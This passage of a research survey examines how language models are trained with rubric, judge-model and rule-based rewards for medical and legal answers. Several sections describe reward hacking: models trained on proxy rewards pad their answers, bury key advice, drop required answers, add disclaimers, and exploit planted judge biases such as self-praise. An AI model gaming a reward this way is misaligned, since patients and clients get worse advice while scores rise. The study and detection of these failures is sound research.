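Splitting HealthBench into a training set and a test set keeps the test conversations out of training. But a model can still learn what this group of physicians tends to ask for and how a particular judge model applies their criteria. The table shows how much training and testing have in common.

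| Project | Criteria in training | Judge in training | Test | Judge in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, main experiment | Written by GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench | GPT-4o-mini |
| Yang and colleagues | General versions of HealthBench's | A language model | HealthBench, CSEDB | GPT-4.1 |
| Ye, Yue and colleagues | HealthBench's | Qwen3-32B | HealthBench Hard | GPT-4.1 |
| *Rubrics as Privileged Information* | HealthBench's | GPT-4.1 | HealthBench | GPT-4.1 |

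*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) keeps the same judge so that a change of judge doesn't put ordinary GRPO at a disadvantage. This makes training methods easier to compare, but the results are weaker evidence of whether patients would get better advice.

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, also compared methods within HealthBench. They trained on one type of criterion at a time, such as accuracy or completeness, instead of adding them all up. This improved scores by 1.1 to 2.6 points across four model sizes. Their best score, 78.8 per cent, can't be compared with the 50.0 for self-graded training, because they relied mainly on the more lenient Qwen3-32B for grading and didn't limit the test to difficult conversations.

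Of these projects, Health-SCORE has the most independent test. It also beat the other reward designs on CSEDB, a Chinese collection with its own criteria for safety and effectiveness. Its HealthBench results are less independent. Experts checked 500 criteria, a tenth of the total, which implies about 5,000. All 477 of HealthBench's health data conversations together contain about that many, so Health-SCORE's 29 general criteria probably draw on the test conversations as well. Criteria that general can't reveal much about any one conversation, but testing on CSEDB avoids the overlap.

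### Rewarding reasoning that leads to an expert's text

Law firms have many old pleadings but few rubrics for grading them. Supervised fine-tuning is the obvious way to use such texts, but it produced the lowest HealthBench score in the comparison by Gunjal and colleagues. When Ye, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on HealthBench's ideal responses, its score on HealthBench Hard with reasoning turned off fell from 19.9 per cent to almost zero.

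Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use the expert's text to reward the reasoning that comes before it. The model reads a question and writes a reasoning trace. The software then calculates how likely the model would be to write the expert's text next:

reward for the reasoning = ln P(expert's text, given the question and the reasoning)

Suppose the expert's text has three tokens. After one reasoning trace, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.36. After another, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.09. The rewards are the natural logs of these products, −1.02 and −2.41. Training compares each trace's reward with the average of the others, so the first trace gets +1.39 and becomes more likely, while the second gets −1.39. The same update also trains the model to write the expert's text after its reasoning,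 as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would.

This method needs no judge or criteria, but it treats one expert's text as the standard. Suppose a lawyer argues in a written defence that the claim came too late. A model that reasons towards a defence based on the contract's wording will make the lawyer's text less probable and earn a lower reward, even if its argument is just as good. The calculation also covers every word of the text, including headings and stock phrases, so some of the reward reflects the lawyer's style.

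In Tang and colleagues' tests on mathematics, the method matched ordinary RLVR on problems with checkable answers. It did better on a mixed collection, partly because RLVR could use only some of the problems. It also beat SFT on proofs, but the researchers measured how probable the reference proofs became, which is very close to what the training rewards. This doesn't show that the model's own proofs were correct. Mathematicians could check those proofs, but a model's pleadings would be harder to judge because lawyers may disagree about them.

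### How well do judge models track lawyers' preferences?

A judge model could compare pleadings without requiring them to resemble a particular text. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judge models make such comparisons on 1,331 pairs of responses to mainly Chinese legal tasks. People with legal training wrote criteria for each task. A model or a set of rules scored the responses, and the researchers paired responses whose scores clearly differed. They kept a pair only if a human annotator agreed that the higher-scoring response was better.

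The table shows how often five judge models picked the better response, in per cent, where guessing would give 50.

| Judge model | All tasks | All tasks, with reference answer | Drafting | Drafting, with reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 88.7 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 71.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 86.1 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
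| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 65.3 |

The best judge does well, but these results probably overstate how good all the judges are. The selection removed close calls and pairs on which the annotator and the automatic scoring disagreed. In a blind check of about one pair in twenty, two people agreed only 79 per cent of the time. The better responses are also a third longer on average, so a judge that simply favours longer responses would get some pairs right.

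Training a model in law doesn't necessarily make it good at judging legal work. LegalOne, which learned to draft documents through reinforcement learning, picked the better draft only 54.8 per cent of the time.

Asking judges to write their own criteria first didn't reliably help either. It changed the overall accuracy of four of these judges by at most 1.3 points and lowered Kimi-K2.5's from 80.7 to 71.8 per cent. Huang, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the judges wrote generic criteria, such as clarity, and missed the legal issues. In medicine, criteria written without a reference answer had worked much better than a single score, but that advantage may not carry over to law.

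Better judges seem to be more useful. Ten judges each picked the best of four answers by a small model, and ranking the judges by the quality of their picks gave almost the same order as this benchmark. The best judge raised the model's average on two legal tests from 51.0 to 54.3 per cent, although the researchers used only 50 questions from each test.

Reference answers helped all five judges overall, but on drafting they helped three and hurt two. With only 124 drafting pairs, differences of a few points could be chance. But the pattern makes sense, because a reference answer helps a judge spot a wrong statute, while a reference pleading could lead it to mark down a good draft for making a different argument.

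## How can a model score well on an approximate reward and answer worse?

Training improves whatever the reward measures, so a model can score higher while getting worse at something the reward leaves out. In an extreme case from law, a model rewarded only for citations, jargon and length almost stopped answering the questions. Rubrics are much better rewards, but in two 2026 experiments on health advice, models trained with them wrote much longer answers. Other judges often rated these answers below the original model's. In one of the experiments, combining the criteria differently recovered over a third of the loss. Language models judged the answers in both experiments, so clinicians still need to confirm the results.

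### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 16 yes/no tasks from LegalBench, such as deciding whether evidence is hearsay. Their reward ignored the answer:

reward = citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

They measured each quantity in standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average, up to a maximum of 3.

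Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0 per cent before training to 7.2 per cent after it. The model was supposed to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent, which accounts for the whole drop. Of the about 35 responses that still ended this way, 66 per cent were correct, compared with 56 per cent before training. That is too few answers to tell whether the model's legal judgement had changed.

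Sahoo and Shenk argue that not answering is the best response to this reward, but the scores only explain why the model writes essays instead of short answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 because it is short and has no citations or jargon, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0. Adding "Answer: Yes" to the end of an essay would hardly change its reward, so the model has little or nothing to gain by leaving the answer out.

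The length limit may explain the missing answers. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250. The answer had to come last, so the software may have cut it off, and the test used the same limit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned habit of not answering. Letting the trained model write longer responses would settle the question.

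This experiment is good evidence that a clear instruction in the prompt doesn't protect behaviour that earns no reward. It doesn't show how often real training goes wrong, because no sensible developer would train a legal model without rewarding correct answers. Most of Unilaw-R1's reward, for example, came from the answer. In real training, the likelier danger is a reward that covers most, but not all, of what matters.

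### When the judge makes mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem with realistic rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric. In one run, GPT-4o-mini judged whether responses met the rubric's criteria, and in another the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the responses, but its grades were not used in training. On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92 per cent.

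Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. It also rose by about 25 points with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, which the pregnant woman with leftover ciprofloxacin can illustrate:

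- The judge accepts part of a criterion. The response should tell her to avoid the drug and explain why, but it gives no explanation.
- The judge fills in something unstated. The response should tell her to get a urine test, but it only mentions that doctors sometimes use one.
- The judge accepts something on the same topic. The response should name fever as a warning sign, but it only tells her to watch for changes.

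The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

Training with the weak judge at first raised the model's HealthBench score, as judged by GPT-4.1, from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, but the score then fell to 27.7 by step 450. Training with the strong judge raised the score to 31.9, and it stayed close to that. The weak judge's own scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only those would have kept training past the best version. This result is also a reason for caution about the main experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini in both training and testing.

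The two judges had performed fairly similarly on ordinary responses. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with medical experts, the weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, about the same as the panel members. This suggests that a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training, where the model learns to write more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

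### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it is given. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the one trained under the strong judge on 500 medical questions, first with the rubrics and then without them. In the 432 cases where the panel had a clear preference both times, it preferred the trained model's response 86 per cent of the time with the rubrics, but the original model's response 82 per cent of the time without them.

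The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubrics. The table shows average ratings on these questions and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical questions, before | Medical questions, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
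| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

In the comparison without rubrics, the panel was instructed to consider conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate response, which probably helped the original model. The decline in factual correctness is more worrying than the decline in conciseness, and all three panel members reported it. On HealthBench the reversal was much milder, and the panel preferred the original model in 57 per cent of the pairs where it had a clear preference both times.

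The decline may come from what the rubrics reward. About 90 per cent of their weight is for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Less than 9 per cent is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Adding a paragraph can meet more of the inclusion criteria and rarely makes the response fail one it already meets. Suppose the extra text meets two more criteria worth 5 points each out of 100, but loses 4 points for a false claim. The reward rises by 6 points, although the patient now has a longer answer with a new error in it.

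This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list what a good answer should contain but not every way an answer could go wrong. HealthBench is more balanced, with 76 per cent of its weight on what an answer should include and 22.5 per cent on what it should avoid, which may be why the damage was smaller there.

During training, the average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The model went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the criteria for including content to meeting 42.5 per cent, but it met slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding errors than before. Disclaimers increased most. When the model met more of the criteria for including content, it also tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false was no higher. A response can therefore contain more errors because it makes more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these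 correlations don't prove that the rubrics caused the errors.

The original model could already write much of what the rubrics rewarded. When the researchers put the criteria in its prompt, its average score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75. The model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the criteria in its prompt. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from the model learning to include material it already knew without being prompted, which takes little new medical skill.

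### How adding up points can hide a serious omission

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to how developers combine criteria than to missing criteria. In its experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score rose while its score on separate physicians' criteria fell by half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters. It failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which was not to bury the advice about seeking care in a long text.

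The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to test whether meeting easy criteria can make up for omitting the most important advice. On a 100-point scale, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about a point, so the last two changes are negligible.

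Their remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

reward = weight of the groups fully met / total weight

Suppose a 10-point group covers the pregnant woman's treatment. It requires the response to warn her against the ciprofloxacin, send her for a urine test and tell her to ask for a suitable antibiotic. If the response does only two of these, it earns no points, whereas ordinary scoring with equal weights would give it 6.7. The language model also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, such as "the response fails if it delays urgent care".

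The table shows how this and other changes affected the 4-billion-parameter model. Both scores come from HealthBench. The first uses detailed criteria for each conversation, and the second uses physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training.

| Reward during training | Detailed criteria | Physicians' consensus criteria | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
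| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Points added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Grouped criteria, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points the model had lost on the physicians' criteria, leaving it 17.3 points below where it started. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so the model can still gain by writing more. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score worked just as well. Gunjal and colleagues had already found this method better than adding up points, so developers may not need the grouping.

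The paper argues that length isn't the cause, because halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter without restoring the lost points. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's. When the researchers instead added a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, answers averaged 4,100 characters and scored 49.3 on the physicians' criteria, but the model learned less, scoring 28.4 on the detailed criteria. ProRubric with a weaker penalty was a reasonable compromise, scoring 48.0 on the physicians' criteria and 30.5 on the detailed ones.

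Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that missing criteria also matter. When they added one criterion requiring the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.2 without any grouping. With ProRubric, it rose to 43.1. They don't count this as part of their method because the new criterion overlaps almost entirely with what the physicians' criteria test. But the result is evidence that developers should fix both the rubric's content and how they combine its criteria.

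Supervised fine-tuning on responses selected for their high rubric scores produced a model that scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, better than training with any of these rewards. It did about as well as ProRubric on the detailed criteria. However, its MedQA score fell from 65.2 to 59.5 per cent, while ProRubric's barely changed, at 65.1. This kind of rubric can therefore be useful for choosing training examples even when it is a poor reward.

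The size of the loss is uncertain because it depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores in the table, measured a fall of 28.1 points on the physicians' criteria, but a model from the same family as the training judge measured only 8.2. DeepSeek's verdicts agreed with physicians' almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek and an OpenAI model both rated the untrained model above the one trained on added points, but their results differed on whether ProRubric was better than no training.

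### Detecting the problem during training

The decline can start early. When the researchers repeated the training with added points, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. A developer who tested the model on separate criteria that early could stop training before using most of the computing time.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need another judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and software measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same text without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The method can reveal that a judge has become unreliable, but not that the rubric is missing something, because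 it takes the rubric as the target.

Another approach is to search the training records for suspicious habits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased a judge so that they would know what to look for. They added a bonus whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B began exploiting the blessing bonus at about step 68 and the self-praise bonus at about step 460. The self-praise bonus did more harm, lowering the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

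The model found a bonus sooner when the feature that triggered it already tended to appear in good responses. Length may be easy to exploit for the same reason, because fuller answers are often better, up to a point.

Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent the questions, rubrics, responses and total scores, but no information about the bonus. The agent compared early and late responses to work out when the habit began. Across six runs, the best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the habit in three runs. But a blessing is much easier to spot than a missing referral. The comparison also doesn't measure false alarms, because each of the six runs contained one planted habit.

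### Exact answers and expert checks

Requiring an exact answer match prevents some of these failures. The legal model would have earned nothing for an essay without an answer, and a model choosing an option letter gains nothing by adding disclaimers. Most problems under exact matching involve parts of the response that the check ignores. For example, the Med-RLVR model tended to give the answer before the reasoning, and Gu and colleagues found an increase in unsupported claims.

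The difference narrows when a check accepts any response that contains the right answer, as Su and colleagues' word-for-word rule did. Such a check works like a rubric whose only criterion is that the response include that answer.

Ordinary exams may not reveal the damage from rubric training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rewarding the model for its total rubric points halved its score on the physicians' criteria but lowered its MedQA score by only 2.6 points. Testing on new conversations would not reveal the damage either if they were graded with the same kind of rubric.

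Experts could look for each failure directly. Physicians could find a judge's mistakes by reviewing criteria that it began marking as met late in training, then comparing its error rate with the rate at an earlier stage. They could find gaps in the rubric by comparing responses from before and after training, without seeing the rubric or the models' names, and choosing the one they would rather a patient received. They should also mark every false claim and how much harm it could do, since a long response can contain many errors even when its error rate is low.

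A physician who reads every word of a response will find buried advice, so researchers need a different test for it. They could give parents one minute to read the response about the feverish baby and then ask the parents what they would do next. Physicians could judge whether those plans were safe.

Lawyers reviewing legal responses should first record whether each response answers the question, then look up every case it cites. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from one set of the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed an automatic check that only required each party's name to have at least three characters. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, and only a search of a case database could establish whether the case exists.

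## Can more of law and medicine be written as rules a program can check?

Some of law and medicine can be written as rules a program can check. Programs already calculate taxes, benefits and deadlines from written rules. In one 2026 experiment, programs that a language model wrote from US tax forms got every new test return right. There is much less evidence that such programs can provide a useful training reward. The most ambitious proposal for law has not been tried, and the experiment closest to it produced small and uneven gains. Results are better in medicine, where two projects have based training on clinical guidelines. When a rule calls for judgement, a program can check whether an argument includes every step, but not whether the steps are right.

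### From legal text to reward

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose rewarding a language model for correctly translating statutes into programs in a formal language. A small separate program, the kernel, checks each translation. It makes sure that every operation gets the right kind of input, so that the translation never adds a date to a sum of money, and it runs tests based on legal commentaries and worked examples. It can also prove that a condition, such as nobody owing negative tax, holds for every possible input.

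A translation earns full reward if it passes both the input check and the tests, partial reward if it passes only the input check, and nothing otherwise. GRPO would compare several translations of the same provision.

The formal language extends Catala, a programming language for statutes that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced in *Catala* (2021). Statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes many paragraphs later. Under section 121 of the US tax code, for example, people who sell their main home pay no tax on the profit if they owned and lived in it for at least two of the last five years. The limit is $250,000, but it rises to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions. A Catala program handles this as follows:

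- If exactly one exception applies, the program returns its value, here $500,000.
- If no exception applies but the general rule does, it returns $250,000.
- If two or more exceptions apply, it reports a conflict.
- If neither the rule nor an exception applies, it reports a gap.

Another exception gives some widowed sellers the $500,000 limit for two years. If a program let both exceptions cover the same sale, it would report a conflict even though both set the same limit. A conflict can mean that the statute is ambiguous, or just that the person translating it into code didn't say which exception comes first. Writing rules this precisely can also expose mistakes elsewhere, as when Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official software for French family benefits.

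### A deadline and a mistake the checks could miss

Heydari and Leowald use German deadlines as an example. Suppose a letter arrives on Friday 30 January 2026 and gives the recipient one month to respond.

1. The day of arrival doesn't count, so the period starts on 31 January. (An exception counts the first day when a period begins on a named date.)
2. The period ends on the day of the next month with the same number as the day of arrival, which would be 30 February.
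3. That date doesn't exist, so the period ends on 28 February.
4. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March.

The kernel can prove that the deadline never falls before the letter's arrival or before the unadjusted end date. But a program can meet both conditions and still get the law wrong. If the translator adds the month to the first day of the period instead of the day of arrival, the program still gives 2 March for this letter, because 31 February also becomes 28 February. For a letter that arrives on 10 March, the right deadline is Friday 10 April. The program gets Saturday 11 April and moves it to Monday 13 April, so a lawyer who relied on it could file too late.

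Heydari and Leowald call this the specification gap. They accept that their method can't close it, but argue that worked examples, automatic tests and lawyers who read the code beside the statute can narrow it. They add that an ordinary language model can also misread a statute, miscalculate or invent sources. This is a good argument for using such programs, but a model trained with a faulty program as its reward would learn the program's mistake, as could happen with the faulty scripts in MedCalc-Bench.

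The tool in *CUTECat* (2024) generated hundreds of thousands of test cases for French and US laws in under seven hours of computing time. Such cases can expose conflicts and gaps, but somebody still has to know the legally correct result for each one. A model could also learn the faulty deadline rule if the tests included only January letters, despite Heydari and Leowald's claim that a model can't game the reward, since the kernel never rewards what it can't certify.

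### How accurate are the translations?

In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate 26 US tax forms and their instructions into programs of more than 10,000 lines in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs. Software ran the programs on sample tax returns, found the cells with wrong values and had the model rewrite the code for those cells. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 66 per cent of new returns completely right when it had web search but no program, while the programs it wrote got all of them right.

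The repairs changed only the programs, so the models didn't learn anything from them. GPT-6's programs needed little repair because its first translations already scored 95 per cent. On forms for the 2024 tax year, GPT-5.5's repaired programs got only 35 per cent of returns right, mainly because of one error in the line that calculates the refund.

A perfect score doesn't prove that a program is correct. The returns used for repair tested over 90 per cent of the cells but only 44 per cent of the branches, the alternative routes through the rules. The final test reached about 73 per cent of branches. So Han and colleagues also compared 50 cells written by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference programs and proved that 43 were equivalent. The model had made mistakes in six of the other seven. In the seventh, the reference was wrong, giving some widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of $200,000.

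These results are impressive, but the material was very favourable. The researchers chose tax forms because officials have already turned the statutes into instructions that ordinary taxpayers can follow. Anyone writing a program directly from a statute would have to work out those instructions themselves.

### Checking a judgement

Heydari and Leowald offer two guarantees. For a deadline, the kernel can guarantee that the date follows from the rules as translated. For questions such as whether a sanction is proportionate, it can guarantee only that the argument covers each required step in the right order and that the conclusion follows from the language model's answers. The steps are to decide whether the sanction has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would do and whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

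This makes a weak reward. Suppose one attempt contains a careful argument that a milder measure would have worked, and another contains the claim that none would, "because sanctions are serious". If both fill in every step and reach a conclusion that fits their answers, they get the same reward, and GRPO would not favor the careful one. The model would learn to stop leaving out steps, which is useful, but not to answer them well.

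A program could at least show where the answer depends on a judgement. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes s(LAW), a language that represents ambiguity and official discretion by returning several answers, depending on how the ambiguity is resolved.

### Do rules settle cases?

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a margin of doubt, which is known as open texture. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle, a toy car or a tank on a war memorial might not be. A program can apply the ban only after someone has decided whether an object is a vehicle.

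Classifying a real situation in legal terms is often the hard part. Merigoux and colleagues describe it as perhaps the greatest challenge for a computer scientist, and they limit Catala to areas of law that involve little of it. Even a deadline can depend on it. If a letter reached the mailbox late on Friday night, somebody must decide whether that counts as arriving on Friday before the program can count the days.

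Drawing on the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent, Heydari and Leowald reply that each court decision leaves fewer open questions for the next court. Suppose a court bans mopeds from the park because the danger their speed poses to pedestrians outweighs the fun of riding them. A later court should then ban a motor scooter that poses the same danger. An ambulance raises a new consideration, so the earlier decision doesn't settle whether to ban it.

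Precedent settles many routine cases, but a precedent can be wrong, or can differ from the new case in a way that matters. Heydari and Leowald cite a case about whether a dredge, a floating digging machine, is a vessel. A US appeals court held that it was not, treating an earlier decision about a construction platform as settling the question. The Supreme Court then ruled that the dredge was a vessel. A model rewarded for following the precedent would have learned the answer that the Supreme Court rejected.

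Legal realists such as the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that judges' moral and political views shape the law more than deduction does. Ronald Dworkin argued that working out what the law is means interpreting it in light of the principles that justify legal practice. If either is right, a program that contains only the written rules leaves out much of what decides cases.

Heydari and Leowald answer that programmers can still formalise the rules judges end up with, whatever produced them, and can use Dworkin's kind of interpretation to decide what to write. They also say that in much of legal practice, the law gives a definite answer once the facts and their similarity to earlier cases are settled. This is a reasonable defence of using programs for routine questions, but it leaves outside the program the disputed facts and comparisons that lawyers spend much of their time on.

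### Has anyone trained a model this way?

Heydari and Leowald report no training run and describe their article as a theoretical foundation. The closest experiment is in *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 6,232 questions about US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The model reads the rules and the facts of one case and writes a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. Software runs the program and compares its output with a stored answer, so the reward still depends on an answer key. Heydari and Leowald would instead test the translation of the rules directly.

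A correct answer scores 1, and a program that runs but gives a wrong answer scores 0. A program that fails to run can score up to 0.2 if the names of its rules resemble those in a reference program, so broken code can score higher than working code with a wrong answer. If one of five attempts crashes and scores 0.1 while the others run and score 0, training favours the crash. The effect is small because this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The crashed attempt gets an advantage of 0.08, while a correct attempt would get 0.8 if the other four scored 0.

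The table shows Qwen2.5-32B's results on difficult questions, with worked examples in the prompt. The first two rows give accuracy in per cent, and the others give F1 scores out of 100.

| Questions | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax owed | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Baggage fees | 15.9 | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| Yes/no claims about tax | 29.1 | 41.6 | 44.0 |
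| Immigration appeals | 10.3 | 35.0 | 40.8 |
| Housing law | 35.1 | 42.0 | 41.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. The gains from reinforcement learning are well within the margin of error, because the test sets contain only 28 to 80 questions each. On the yes/no tax claims, the untrained model scored 62.8 when it answered without writing a program, higher than any trained model scored with one.

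The results may understate what models can do today, because the researchers selected questions that strong models had sometimes failed and Qwen2.5-32B is an old model. GPT-6's success with tax forms suggests that a newer model would produce more programs worth rewarding. However, the tax questions use an unusually clear version of the law. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), they cover nine sections of the tax code that researchers edited to remove ambiguity.

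Dou and colleagues also examined questions that three stronger models failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90 per cent of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. For tax amounts, about half came from getting the facts wrong, such as a person's filing status. Letting models look up the statutes as they work doesn't reliably help. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, found that weaker models often got worse at the calculations when they could do this.

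### Clinical guidelines as rewards

Medicine has gone further, with two projects basing the reward on rules that a computer can run. Shen and colleagues turned guidelines into programs, which supplied the answers to the training questions for MedGuideX. MedCalc-Env similarly gets its answers from medical calculators.

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, also reward the route to the answer. They point out two difficulties. Several routes through the guidelines can support the same decision, so comparing the model with only one of them penalises good reasoning. A valid route can also stop short of the answer, for instance at a test when the question asks about treatment. Their method, GUIDER, therefore compares the model's route with four possible ones and gives credit for it only when the answer is right:

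reward = correct answer × (1 + 0.2 × agreement with the guideline routes)

The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MedGUIDE, a test based on cancer guidelines. Both scores are out of 100.

| Training | Answer accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| SFT on answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
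| SFT, then reinforcement learning, on answers and one route | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Rewarding answers alone barely improved adherence, and training on a single route reduced accuracy. GUIDER did better on both measures, but it doesn't run the guideline as a program. The model being trained proposes the four routes, and software measures agreement by counting shared words, so "low potassium" and "hypokalaemia" would count as a mismatch even though they mean the same thing. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge this and also note that language models judged several of the test results.

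Turning a guideline into a program is hard. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, had Claude Opus 4.5 translate British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer. Clinicians rated only about 55 per cent of the lung cancer translations fully correct. Most errors were missing details, such as the word "urgent". Some recommendations weren't rules about patients, such as one that every regional cancer network should have rapid access to a type of scan.

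Missing information is another problem. One rule is to offer a CT scan to people who have an abnormal pancreas and no jaundice. The program treats anything missing from the notes as false, so it assumes a patient has no jaundice unless the notes record it. If developers used this program to compute rewards, a model would get credit for making the same assumption and none for asking about jaundice. Gupta and colleagues say that clinicians would need to distinguish absent findings from unknown ones.

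### How much work do such rules cover?

None of these projects estimates what share of a lawyer's or doctor's work could be checked this way. Merigoux and colleagues list taxes, family benefits, pensions, fines and billing contracts as suitable areas. Heydari and Leowald claim that most legal reasoning could already be checked this way, but they argue this from the growth of precedent and don't count cases. The 55 per cent for lung cancer isn't such an estimate either, because it measures how well one model translated a guideline, not how many of a doctor's decisions the guideline settles.

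A law firm could roughly estimate how much of its work can be written as rules by sampling closed files and marking each decision as a calculation, a classification of facts or a judgement. It should also record what went wrong, since most mistakes may not involve the rules that are easiest to check. Heydari and Leowald cite figures from a newsletter for Oregon lawyers in which missed deadlines account for 28 per cent of malpractice claims. A program could prevent a lawyer from missing a deadline by miscalculating it, but would not help if nobody wrote the deadline in the diary.
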